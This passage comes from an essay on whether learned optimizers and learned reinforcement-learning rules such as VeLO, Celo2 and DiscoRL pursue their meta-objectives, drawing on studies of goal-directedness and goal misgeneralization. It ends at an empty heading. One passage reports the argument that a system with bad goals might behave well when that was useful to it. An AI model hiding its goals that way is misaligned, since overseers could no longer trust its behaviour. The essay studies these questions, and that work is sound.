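This works for language models because researchers can test the relevant abilities separately. With a frozen schedule, it is hard to say what the unused abilities would be. The schedule in the earlier example ended at a loss of 0.130 because it couldn't detect the reset. If we count that as a missing ability, the schedule used every ability it had and scores 1, as would any other rigid device.

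Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a language model navigating to a goal square in a grid. They first changed the grids in ways that left the task equally hard, such as rotating them or swapping the start and the goal, and found no significant difference in performance. They then added a useless key. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key.

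We can give update rules a test of the first kind by multiplying the loss by 10. The minimum stays at $w=3$, so a rule that pursued only the lowest loss would behave as before. But the gradients are ten times larger, so gradient descent starting at 0 with a step size of 0.1 alternates between 0 and 6 forever. Lion passes if we leave out weight decay, because it uses only the sign of its averaged gradients, and Adam very nearly passes. Plain gradient descent's failure counts against the claim that it pursues a low loss as such, but a rule can pass just by discarding the scale of the gradient.

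Arghal and colleagues then recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's internal states, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. The researchers argue that behavioural tests need this kind of support, partly because a system with bad goals might behave well when doing so was useful to it.

Some tests already combine the two kinds of evidence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria for agents, describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. Its lowest level for purpose is "No goal representation; behavior purely reactive." A thermostat presumably belongs there, but the Go network is also reactive, and Orseau and colleagues used it to show that a reactive system can lead observers to take the intentional stance. The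 test also checks whether a system resists being redirected, whereas a good update rule should switch to a new loss as soon as its user supplies one.

### Is there an objective answer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no test can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of its arguments are about MEG. One example is a mouse looking for cheese in a grid that has none. Since no path leads to cheese, wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, and we can't tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. In another example, the mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

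The first case is close to Scheffler's cat, and MEG gives both a score of zero. That seems right if, like MacDermott and colleagues, we treat MEG as a measure of evidence. A zero then means that we can't tell what the mouse wants from its behaviour in this grid, and should watch it somewhere else. Similarly, we can't tell what an update rule pursues from its behaviour on a flat region of a loss.

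Their argument about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. We can always add another condition to a goal, and the behaviour will often fit both versions. Update rules have the same problem, as the schedule 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 shows. Adding a second direction with a different curvature separates the next loss, the average loss and the final loss as candidate objectives, but other candidates will still agree on the new task, and no finite set of tasks can exclude every alternative.

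They also think it is unrealistic to study one agent against a fixed background. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's strategy, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. The same would be true of two update rules training competing networks, where each network's loss depends on the other's parameters.

They argue that looking inside the system doesn't solve the problem, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is fairly weak evidence that goals can't be found inside systems, since it concerns only one way of reading the raw weights of very simple networks. Arghal and colleagues had more success with a language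 model's activations.

One reply is that these measures are useful even if they rest on simplifying assumptions. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this, as long as researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only where they fit.

A stronger reply is that a measurement, such as speed, can depend on a frame and still be objective once we have chosen the frame. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency is relative in this way. An observer has to decide where the system ends, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Without such decisions, even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. In the two-step example, anyone who uses the same options and utility as we did will calculate the same scores of 1.39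 and 0.19.

However, Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open how to make it. The comparison with speed is weaker than it sounds, because we can convert a speed measurement from one frame to another, but no such conversion exists for goals.

For update rules, we can decide whether to count the outer loop as part of the system based on what we want to know. Someone choosing a rule for a new task can leave it out, because they only want to know what the frozen rule will do there. The designer of the meta-training needs to include it, because they want to know what kind of rule will come out. The two can disagree about whether "the learned optimizer" pursues the meta-objective and both be right, because they are using the term for different systems.

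Frozen update rules are also easier to test than mice or language models. Arghal and colleagues note that behaviour can in principle identify a goal if an experimenter can see everything, design new environments at will, and assume that the system is a perfect optimizer. With a frozen rule, we can record every input and restart the rule as often as we like on any loss we choose. But we can't assume that it is a perfect optimizer, because a rule that lowers the loss on some tasks may do something quite different on others.

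## How learned optimizers fail outside their training tasks

A frozen rule can reach a low loss on tasks like those in its meta-training whether or not it has an objective. New tasks are more informative because competing accounts of what the rule is doing predict different results on them.

Suppose a search selected a rule for low final loss. If the rule pursues low final loss, it should find other ways to reach it when the usual ones stop working. If it pursues a proxy, something that always accompanied low final loss during meta-training, it should competently reach the proxy on new tasks even where the final loss stays high. If it only carries out learned responses, it should do well where the gradients and running statistics resemble those of meta-training, and fail elsewhere without consistently reaching any other outcome.

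To test this last prediction, we need to measure familiarity separately from the rule's success, for example by checking whether an input stays within the range that occurred in meta-training. If "familiar" just meant that the rule had succeeded, the prediction would be true by definition.

### Losing an ability or keeping the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of failing on new tasks. In its main experiment, an agent in the video game CoinRun had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agent still crossed the levels skilfully but mostly ignored the coin and went to the end.

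*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the end of the level. When the coin was placed elsewhere in testing, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its abilities but seems to pursue a different goal. Dying on the way or getting stuck would have been a failure of capability. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made goal misgeneralization much less common.

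A claim that an agent pursues a proxy should be tested by predicting its behavior. The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right. To distinguish the two, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests it was simply moving right.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization uses Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices. A policy meets the definition if it earns little reward in the new setting, but assuming it has a goal still predicts its behaviour better than assuming it is a device. In a small grid, a policy that kept going to the goal's old position had a 99.99 per cent probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorized a path and moved randomly when it started elsewhere had a 7 per cent probability of being one.

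*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a looser definition. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, in the sense that slight tuning would be enough for it to do the task well, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent that goal internally.

In one experiment, agents collected apples while monsters chased them. The agents could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact. In runs of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. When agents trained on these runs were given 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on runs of 100 steps didn't have this problem. Learned optimizers often face a similar change in run length, because researchers meta-train them on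 short runs and then use them on long ones.

### Unfamiliar gradients, models and run lengths

Andrychowicz and colleagues meta-trained the 2016 optimizer on a network with one layer of 20 sigmoid units, whose outputs rise smoothly from 0 to 1. It still beat the hand-written rules on a network with 40 units and on one with two layers. But when the researchers replaced the sigmoid units with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, it could no longer train the network properly.

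Learned responses would explain this pattern well. Adding units barely changes the gradients. Replacing sigmoid units with ReLU units changes them more, because a sigmoid passes back at most a quarter of the gradient, while a ReLU passes back all of it or none. The paper's only explanation is that the change made training behave too differently. Optimizers later meta-trained on image networks with ReLU units worked well, even on types of image that were not used in meta-training. ReLU was therefore a problem only for an optimizer that had never trained a network with it.

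VeLO works on a much wider range of tasks. It matched or beat the usual hand-written rules when training networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes and networks that detect objects in photographs, although its meta-training included neither kind of task. Someone who thinks VeLO pursues low final loss could reasonably cite these results.

VeLO's failures fit that idea less well. Metz and colleagues found that it fell behind hand-written rules on models with more than about 500 million parameters. Only a few of its meta-training tasks used models even a twentieth of that size. When VeLO was used to train a language model with 8 billion parameters, training was unstable, and VeLO did worse at each step than an untuned hand-written rule that used a quarter as much data per step.

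Even at 100 million parameters, many language-model runs diverged because the numbers passing between the model's layers kept growing. Adding a very small weight decay fixed this. VeLO didn't prevent the growth, although its updates could have shrunk the parameters and its inputs gave it some information about the problem, including the parameters' mean and variance and the recent course of the loss.

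VeLO also did worse in runs approaching or exceeding 200,000 steps, the length of the longest runs in its meta-training. On one task, predicting the energy of crystals, it did far better than the tuned hand-written rule in runs of up to about 150,000 steps, but its own results got worse in runs of 200,000 steps or more.

This is hard to reconcile with the pursuit of low final loss. A rule given 200,000 steps can always do as well as it would with 150,000, and needs no new ability to do so, by training as if for the shorter run and then barely changing the parameters. VeLO may have had no way to predict that the longer run would go badly, but the extra steps still should not have harmed a rule that could preserve a good result.

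This case doesn't suggest a proxy either, since VeLO did badly at the step the user had specified as the last. The same is true of its results on a simulated four-legged ant, which is rewarded roughly for how far it walks to the right. With one reinforcement learning method, VeLO trained the ant to walk, though less well than Adam did. With evolution strategies, the ant only learned to stand in place. The ant doesn't move before training, so this result reflects VeLO's failure to get it walking rather than a pursuit of stability over distance.

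### An independent test of VeLO

*Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared VeLO with five hand-written rules on four larger tasks. The hand-written rules used default settings, which for the Adam variants included a warmup and a gradual decay of the step size. The table compares VeLO's losses after a fixed number of steps with those of the best hand-written rule.

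| Task | Training loss: VeLO | Training loss: best other | Validation loss: VeLO | Validation loss: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting clicks on advertisements | 0.1229 | 0.1220 | 0.1240 | 0.1237 |
| Reconstructing medical scans | 0.2804 | 0.2692 | 0.2851 | 0.2850 |
| Classifying photographs | 0.1046 | 0.0470 | 1.5017 | 1.6345 |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.0153 | 0.0165 | 0.0522 | 0.0462 |

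VeLO had the lowest training loss on only one of the four tasks. Metz and colleagues had reported much better results on tasks from the same collection, but there they compared VeLO only with Adam. Four tasks are too few to judge how good VeLO is in general, but they show that it isn't reliably better than rules that need no meta-training.

VeLO's results on the photograph and molecule tasks don't consistently suggest that it pursued a proxy, namely performance on data the model hadn't trained on. On the photograph task, it had the lowest validation loss of all, although its training loss was more than twice the best one. But on the molecule task, it had the highest validation loss of all six rules and the lowest training loss. Rezk and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for its good validation results. They suggest that when models overfit, a rule that lowers the training loss less effectively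 can end up with a better model.

Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that behaviour in the new setting be consistent with some goal, and behaviour on a single task nearly always is. Langosco and colleagues' permeable-wall experiment was a better test because they had stated the possible goals beforehand, and those goals would lead to different behaviour.

### Training past the stated end

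The best candidate for competent pursuit of a proxy is VeLO's behaviour when it is given the wrong number of steps. Throughout meta-training, runs ended at the step VeLO was given as the end, so low loss at the stated end always coincided with low loss at the real end, just as the coin in CoinRun was always at the end of the level during training.

Rezk and colleagues found that VeLO's results depended heavily on the number of training steps it was given in advance. They tried the number that would fit into the time allowed, and then three quarters of it. VeLO reached the target training loss for predicting clicks only with the smaller number, and for predicting properties of molecules only with the larger one. In their view, users therefore have to tune the number for each problem.

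Metz and colleagues looked at what happens when training continues after the stated end. They compared four ways of continuing:

- leave VeLO as it is and let the step count pass the stated total;
- restart VeLO completely on the partly trained model and state the length of the continuation;
- keep VeLO's running statistics, set the step count back to zero and state the length of the continuation;
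- keep the running statistics and the step count, and raise the stated total.

The researchers tested ways to continue training with VeLO beyond the total number of steps it was first given. They used 620 tasks, each with 20,000 steps divided at a random point that was halfway on average. Leaving VeLO unchanged gave the worst final loss in 52 per cent of the tests, and in the runs the researchers examined, the model tended to diverge slowly. A complete restart was the second worst, often with a sharp initial rise in the loss. Raising the stated total was the best way to continue in 49 per cent of the tests, but a single run with the right total from the beginning beat it 54 per cent of the time.

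This looks like goal misgeneralization as Shah and colleagues define it. VeLO can still train these models for 20,000 steps, since it usually does so when the user states the right number. When the stated number is too small, its updates serve the goal of a low loss at the stated end of training but don't produce a low loss at the real end.

However, VeLO's only information about when a run will stop is the stated end. A rule that pursued low loss at the real end would therefore also aim at the stated end. We can't infer from VeLO's behaviour before then whether it pursues low loss at the real end or at the stated one.

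After the stated end of training, VeLO's updates gradually make the model worse. A rule that pursued low loss at the real end should keep improving the model, or at least leave it alone. The slow divergence is compatible with pursuing low loss at the stated end, but so is any other later behaviour, because that goal doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. The divergence is therefore only weak evidence that VeLO pursues this proxy.

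A rule that simply follows a clock can also explain most of the results. Suppose we apply the earlier late-decay schedule, which begins to shrink its steps at 80 per cent of the stated run, to the same noisy problem with two directions, state a length of 100 steps, and then continue to 200. The expected losses, without the constant noise term, are:

| How the run reaches step 200 | Loss at step 200 |
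|---|---|
| Stated length of 200 from the start | 0.033 |
| Stated length raised from 100 to 200 at step 100 | 0.041 |
| Clock restarted at step 100, with a stated length of 100 | 0.044 |
| No change, so the steps keep shrinking | 0.098 |

This is the same order that Metz and colleagues found for VeLO. (The schedule has no running statistics, so its two kinds of restart are identical.) The schedule also shows the sharp rise after a restart, because the first step of size 1 raises the loss from 0.12 to about 0.6. Yet it consists only of a clock and a list of step sizes. It meets Shah and colleagues' conditions as well as VeLO does, but it doesn't meet those of Langosco and colleagues, because its formula predicts every step exactly and attributing a goal to it couldn't improve the predictions.

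If we leave the schedule unchanged after step 100, its loss still falls slightly, whereas VeLO's tends to rise. One of VeLO's inputs represents the completed fraction of the run as $\tanh(10(t/T-1.1))$, which rises to −0.76 at the end of a normal run. When a run goes 30 per cent over, this input reaches 0.96, a value it never had in meta-training, and the network could respond to it in almost any way. Together, the clock and the unfamiliar input explain both the early drop and the later damage without requiring VeLO to have a goal.

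### Rules that keep working on larger models and longer runs

Several recent rules work far outside their meta-training. The way their designers achieved this matters for what we can conclude from it.

Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Versatile Optimizers on a Compute Diet*, meta-trained an optimizer called Celo on four small image tasks. They first trained a network that computes updates, then froze it and trained a second network to adjust the overall step size. To vary the tasks, they also divided the model's starting parameters in each inner run by a random number between 0.001 and 1,000, then multiplied the parameters by the same number whenever the model used them. This changes the size of the model's gradients without changing its outputs before training.

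On each of 17 unfamiliar tasks, Celo's score was the final loss of the best tuned Adam run divided by Celo's final loss. The average over the middle half of the scores was 1.20, so Celo usually reached a lower loss than Adam. The average fell to 1.07 without the artificial variation and to 0.89 when both networks trained together. Like VeLO, Celo stretched its step-size schedule to fit the stated length of the run.

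But Celo did not generalize to large models, and its designers attributed this to the learned schedule. Moudgil and colleagues therefore removed the schedule in Celo2 and let the user set the step size. With this change and updates of a standard size, the rule stayed stable even on the 1.3-billion-parameter language model.

In another test, Celo2 trained an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times the length of its longest meta-training run, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps. On Atari games, it did about as well as tuned AdamW, while VeLO plateaued at a much lower score. For most of these tests, the researchers tried seven step sizes for both Celo2 and AdamW and added a standard warmup and decay. The comparison between those two is therefore fair, but VeLO had to set its own step sizes.

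In July 2026, Huang and colleagues described ELO, a way of meta-training on longer runs. They start from the observation that errors accumulate. If $\epsilon_n$ is the rule's error at step $n$, then the model's distance from where it should ideally be at a later step $m$ is roughly

$$\theta_m-\theta_m^* \approx \sum_{n=0}^{m-1} C_{n,m}\,\epsilon_n$$

where $C_{n,m}$ describes how an error at step $n$ carries through to step $m$. Late steps are therefore the most likely to go wrong. But meta-training usually begins each run with a new random model, so it keeps practising the early steps long after the rule has mastered them.

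In each run, ELO saves the model's state when the loss is lowest, just before it levels off or rises. Later runs often start from that saved state, so more of the meta-training covers the steps where the update rule fails. These harder runs made meta-training unstable, which is why ELO begins with the imitation phase described earlier.

Meta-training Celo2 with ELO took less than seven hours of GPU time and improved it on every language and image task tested. On language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, the new version beat both AdamW and Muon, a recent hand-written rule that strengthens weak directions in the update. Muon was still the best at 1.3 billion parameters.

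The largest increase in run length came in October, in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026). Its update rule was meta-trained on runs of 160 steps, then used for 100,000 steps on BERT-Tiny, a small language model. It ended with a validation loss of 3.463, compared with 3.810 for Adam.

The rule keeps averages of past gradients from separate periods, with longer periods for older gradients. At each step, a network divides the update among them:

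$$\Delta\theta = -\sum_h \alpha_h S_h$$

where $S_h$ is the average for period $h$ and $\alpha_h$ is its weight. The network first gives every period a share, none of them negative, and then scales the shares up or down together. It works from summary statistics that have the same form for any model.

The BERT-Tiny result has two caveats: Adam trained the layers that convert words to numbers and back, and the hand-written rules ran with default settings, so a tuned Adam might have done better. The result also depended on the rule's long memory. With memory limited to the 63 steps covered in meta-training, the loss was 3.824, slightly worse than Adam's. The rule did better with a much longer history than meta-training had covered, so a learned response can sometimes extend well beyond its original range.

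### Does robustness show that a rule pursues its objective?

These improvements mostly look like good engineering. Randomly rescaling parameters during meta-training exposes the rule to a wider range of gradients, and starting from saved states exposes it to late steps. Standardizing the size of updates prevents badly sized ones, however strange the input, and a weighted average of recent gradients is usually a sensible direction. A rule that only carries out learned responses should benefit from all of these changes.

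The improvements don't rule out pursuit, because a rule that pursued low final loss might benefit too. But Celo2's history counts against treating its success as evidence of pursuit. The learned schedule, with its late drop in loss, was the main reason to think that VeLO pursued low final loss. Celo2 worked on large models after its designers had removed the learned schedule and left the user to set one.

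The search selected Celo2 for low average loss over short runs, but its best results are low final losses after long runs. If these results showed what Celo2 pursues, it would be something other than its meta-objective. The more natural explanation is that Celo2 computes good update directions, and the user's schedule turns them into a low final loss by shrinking the steps towards the end of the run.

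Robustness also can't be enough for a rule to count as pursuing an objective, because hand-written rules are often more robust than learned ones. Adam, for example, trained the ant better than VeLO did. If working in more situations meant having an objective to a greater degree, Adam would have one to a greater degree than VeLO, at least on tasks like this one. People who hold the deflationary view can accept this, but it is awkward for anyone who thinks VeLO got its goal from learning.

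A better sign of pursuing an objective would be changing methods when one isn't working. *Reinforcement Learning to Choose Optimizers* (van der Schelling, Toshniwal and Bessa, 2026) describes a learned policy that repeatedly decides which of several existing optimizers to run next and for how long. The optimizers include both gradient-based and gradient-free methods, and each starts from the best solution so far. On 100 new problems, the policy did better than any single optimizer in its set, except when very little computation was available. It also remained effective on families of problems absent from its training.

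This is closer to finding another way to reach the same goal. Still, the designers chose the available optimizers, and a policy could learn to switch whenever progress slows without comparing the likely results of each choice. An earlier study of other learned optimization methods found that they failed on unfamiliar problems where classical methods remained reliable.

### Failure with a goal, and a better experiment

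A defender of learned goals can object that failure in unfamiliar surroundings proves little about whether a system has a goal, since people and animals fail in them too. A good driver in a country where people drive on the other side of the road may turn into the wrong lane, but she still wants to get home. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that skilfully followed a partner around an obstacle course but got stuck when they turned its view upside down. Getting stuck is no reason to think that the agent had no goal when its view was the right way up.

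This objection is right about single failures. The ReLU result doesn't show that the 2016 optimizer had no objective on sigmoid networks. But we still say the driver wants to get home, partly because after her mistake she slows down, copies the other cars, or gives up and takes the train.

VeLO sometimes does something comparable, since it takes smaller steps when the loss it receives starts to rise, but it didn't recover in the cases described here. When the language-model runs diverged, the researchers, not VeLO, found a remedy. We could explain these results by giving VeLO a goal that fits its successes and blaming every failure on a lack of ability, but we could explain any other results equally well that way.

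Familiar inputs and helpful responses usually occur together, so a useful experiment would separate them with tasks where every input stays within its meta-training range but the usual response makes the final loss worse. For instance, shrinking the steps near the stated end helps only if it removes noise. On a noiseless quadratic with a single curvature of 0.01, the late-decay schedule leaves 19 per cent of the starting loss after 100 steps, while a constant step size of 1 leaves 13 per cent. On this task, a rule that pursues low loss at the stated end should keep its steps large if it can detect the lack of noise, whereas a rule that responds only to the time remaining will still shrink them. VeLO could detect the lack of noise from its averages of past gradients over several time spans.

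In the opposite kind of task, some inputs would fall outside their usual range, but the usual response would be just as useful. Success on such a task would be evidence against the view that the optimizer relies only on learned responses, and failure would be evidence for it.

One success of the first kind wouldn't prove much, because meta-training might have included noiseless tasks, so keeping the steps large could itself be a learned response. The researchers would need to know what the meta-training tasks were like and test the rule on many obstacles that none of them contained. If a frozen rule kept overcoming such obstacles, we would have good reason to say that it pursued a low final loss, because a fixed set of learned responses would become a less likely explanation with each success.

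## DiscoRL: a learned reinforcement-learning rule that makes its own predictions

Lion and VeLO both start from the gradient of a loss that a person wrote. In reinforcement learning, much of the difficulty is in choosing the loss, because a move that earns nothing now may matter a great deal a hundred moves later. DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, uses a learned rule, itself a neural network, to set the agent's loss after each stretch of play. The rule also trains the agent to make predictions whose meaning no person chose. The system therefore contains predictions, which nobody has shown for VeLO, but it is less clear whether they belong to the rule or to the agent.

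### The learned policy gradient

Hand-written reinforcement learning methods often train an agent to estimate values, meaning the total reward to expect from each situation. They usually move each estimate towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next situation, which is called bootstrapping. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) tested whether an outer loop could find a substitute for values by itself. The resulting rule is called the learned policy gradient.

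For each situation, their agent outputs probabilities for its actions and a vector $y$ of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. After every 20 steps of play, the rule, a recurrent network, processes those steps backwards. At each step it receives the reward, a marker for the end of an episode, the discount factor (which sets how much later rewards count), the probability of the action taken, and $y$ for the current and next situations. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$ and a target vector $\hat y$. The agent's parameters then move in the direction

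$$\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;-\;\alpha_y\,\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

averaged over the agent's experience. A positive $\hat\pi$ makes the action $a$ more likely in situation $s$. The other term brings $y$ closer to its target, with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measuring how far apart they are.

Twenty steps is short compared with some training episodes, which lasted 2,000. Suppose a corridor takes 100 steps to cross and has a reward at the end. Only the last 20 steps include the reward. But if $y$ comes to mark the situations in those steps, the 20 steps before them end in a marked situation, and the rule can respond to the mark as it would to a reward. After five such stages, the mark reaches the start of the corridor.

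The experiments showed something like this. When Oh and colleagues trained a small network to predict true values from $y$, it was almost as accurate as one that used a standard method's value estimates, and much better at recovering values for smaller discount factors. When they instead supplied a hand-written value function and let the outer loop learn only how to change the policy, the resulting rule did much worse.

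The outer loop used only toy problems, mostly small grids, yet the rule trained agents to above human level on 14 Atari games. The rule still performed worse on Atari overall than A2C, a standard hand-written method.

### One update in DiscoRL

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the project page for their *Nature* article "Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms", describe a much larger version. They released one rule, Disco103, and a developer called asystemoffields, in *disco-torch*, rewrote it for another software library and listed what an agent has to output:

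- its policy, as a score for each action;
- $y$, 600 numbers for the current situation;
- $z$, another 600 numbers for each available action;
- $q$, an estimate of the future reward after each action;
- a forecast, for each action, of its own policy one step later.

People fixed the meaning of $q$ and of the policy forecast. Only $y$ and $z$ get their meaning from the outer loop. One update then goes as follows:

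1. The agent plays for a stretch, 29 steps in the developer's example, and the software stores its actions, rewards and outputs.
2. Hand-written code uses $q$ and the rewards to calculate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected.
3. A recurrent network processes the stretch from the last step to the first, so its output for each step can depend on everything that followed. A slower recurrent network, whose memory lasts for the agent's whole training run, adjusts the signals inside it.
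4. The rule outputs a target policy and targets for $y$ and $z$ at each step.
5. Adam changes the agent's parameters to bring its outputs closer to the targets.

The agent's loss is therefore roughly

$$D(\hat\pi,\pi_\theta)+D(\hat y,y_\theta)+D(\hat z,z_\theta)+L_{\text{fixed}}$$

where $D$ measures the difference from the target and $L_{\text{fixed}}$ trains the outputs with a fixed meaning. Disco103 is an update rule in a wider sense than VeLO, because it produces the loss and leaves the step to Adam. Lan, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Optimize for Reinforcement Learning*, did the opposite. Their outer loop learned how to turn gradients into steps and kept a hand-written loss.

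### The meta-objective and its gradient

The outer loop scores a rule by how much reward agents earn after training with it. In the notation used for other rules,

$$J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{games}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\big[G(\theta_N)\big]$$

where $\theta_0$ is a new agent's starting parameters, $\theta_N$ its parameters after $N$ updates, and $G$ the total reward it can then expect in its game, with later rewards discounted. This is the form that Oh and colleagues gave for the learned policy gradient. The gradient follows from the chain rule:

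$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\theta_N}{\partial\phi}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\theta G(\theta_N)\right]$$

The factor on the right indicates which changes to the agent would earn more reward. The outer loop estimates it by having the updated agent play. The other factor describes how the rule's parameters affect the agent through all its updates.

A toy game shows how this works. One of two actions gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the rewarded action differs from game to game. The toy rule has one parameter, $\phi$. It sets the target for the action just taken to $p+\phi r$, where $p$ is the action's current probability and $r$ is its reward. Suppose $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and the agent starts at $\theta=0$, so $p=0.5$. If it chooses the rewarded action, one step of size 1 moves $\theta$ to $\phi$, and the action's probability becomes $1/(1+e^{-\phi})$. The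 derivative of this probability with respect to $\phi$ is 1/4 at $\phi=0$, so the outer loop raises $\phi$. If the agent chooses the other action, $\phi$ has no effect because $r=0$. The outer loop therefore arrives at a rule that makes rewarded actions more likely, but $\phi$ does not encode which action is rewarded in any particular game.

At full scale, the calculation takes a lot of computing resources because the agent's updates are gradient steps, so the outer loop needs derivatives of derivatives. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reorganised the calculation and cut its memory use more than tenfold in some cases. Discovering Disco103 still took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores, according to *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026).

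### How well the rule works

The outer loop for an earlier version, Disco57, used 57 Atari games. Disco57 then trained new agents on the same games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the *Nature* article, reports that the middle half of the scores averaged 13.86, higher than for any earlier hand-designed rule. Atari scores are usually scaled so that random play is 0 and a human player is 1, so typical results were far above human level.

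Oh and colleagues also used Disco57 to train agents on two collections that its outer loop had not used, ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both collections to the outer loop and obtained Disco103. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They report that performance rose with the number, variety and complexity of the games used for discovery, and with the total amount of experience.

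The learned policy gradient had also benefited from more varied toy tasks, especially ones in which the first action determined a reward much later. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) chose the toy tasks automatically during meta-training.

Gaspard (2026) repeated the discovery procedure on a small scale in *GREMLIN*. He replaced the human-designed games with sixteen games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. He used about 225 million steps of experience, whereas Disco57 had needed about 34 billion to reach its best rule. He then trained new agents for 4 million steps on six human-designed tasks. The table gives their mean scores (higher is better).

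| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on every task, so training a rule on random games can improve its performance on other tasks. This result comes from a single discovery run, and scores varied a lot between agents. On Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34.

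Disco103's results are more surprising, since it beat DQN on only two of the six tasks, even though the last four are Atari games used in its discovery. But Gaspard's agents were small networks that received the console's memory instead of images. Disco103's advantage seems to depend on the kind of agent it trains or on how long the training lasts.

*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding such rules, using the learned policy gradient and some smaller rules as test cases. Language models could propose good algorithms after few trials if they started from a good one. Training a second network to copy a learned rule sometimes improved it without further play. Replacing a rule with a short formula worked poorly if the rule was recurrent or had many inputs. Disco103 has both features, so it will probably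 be hard to find a version that people can read line by line, as they can with Lion.

### Who is forecasting?

Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL's invented predictions contain information about upcoming events, including large rewards and how random the agent's policy will be. If a world model is an internal state that tracks features of the environment and can be used to predict it, these predictions are at least part of one. They are still far from a simulator, because you can't predict the next screen just from knowing that a large reward is near.

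This partial model most naturally belongs to the agent. The agent's network computes $y$ and $z$ from what it observes, while the rule receives rewards, policies and predictions, but not the screen. A new agent starts with meaningless predictions even if the rule is fully trained. The same frozen rule can train agents for Breakout and for NetHack, so anything specific to Breakout must be in the Breakout agent. If we deleted the rule after training, the agent would still make its predictions.

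But the agent doesn't use these forecasts when it plays. It chooses its moves from its policy scores, which are separate outputs from $y$ and $z$. Learning to produce $y$ and $z$ may improve the parts of the network that they share with the policy, but only the rule takes the predictions as inputs. If a signal's content depends on whatever uses it, as Millikan and Papineau hold, then what $y$ represents depends on the rule. The agent produces the forecast and the rule uses it, so during training it seems best to attribute the forecast to both together.

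Disco103 can raise the target for a move that reduces immediate reward because the agent's predictions a few steps later resemble those that usually come before a reward. Adam works only from gradients, so it can train a far-sighted agent only if a person has designed the loss to account for later rewards.

The backward pass can make the rule seem to predict more than it does. When the rule computes a target for step 5, steps 6 to 29 have already happened, so information from them is hindsight. Only predictions about what happens after the stretch are about the future.

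The published descriptions of $y$ and $z$ also concern events later in play, rather than how updates will change the learner. Goldie and colleagues point out that meta-gradient methods treat the algorithm itself as an agent. On this view, the rule's actions are the targets it outputs, and its environment is a learner that changes in response. A model of that environment would predict how the learner will play after further updates. A forecast that a ball is about to hit a brick could help the rule choose a good target, but it doesn't predict how that target will change the learner.

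Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, found a related limit when they used Disco103 to train agents alongside partners that were also learning. Like many hand-written rules, Disco103 does not account for how changing one agent will change what its partner learns next. Even so, in a cooperative cooking game with unfamiliar partners, agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 on average, compared with 2.99 for agents trained by a standard hand-written method.

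### What the rule's memory represents

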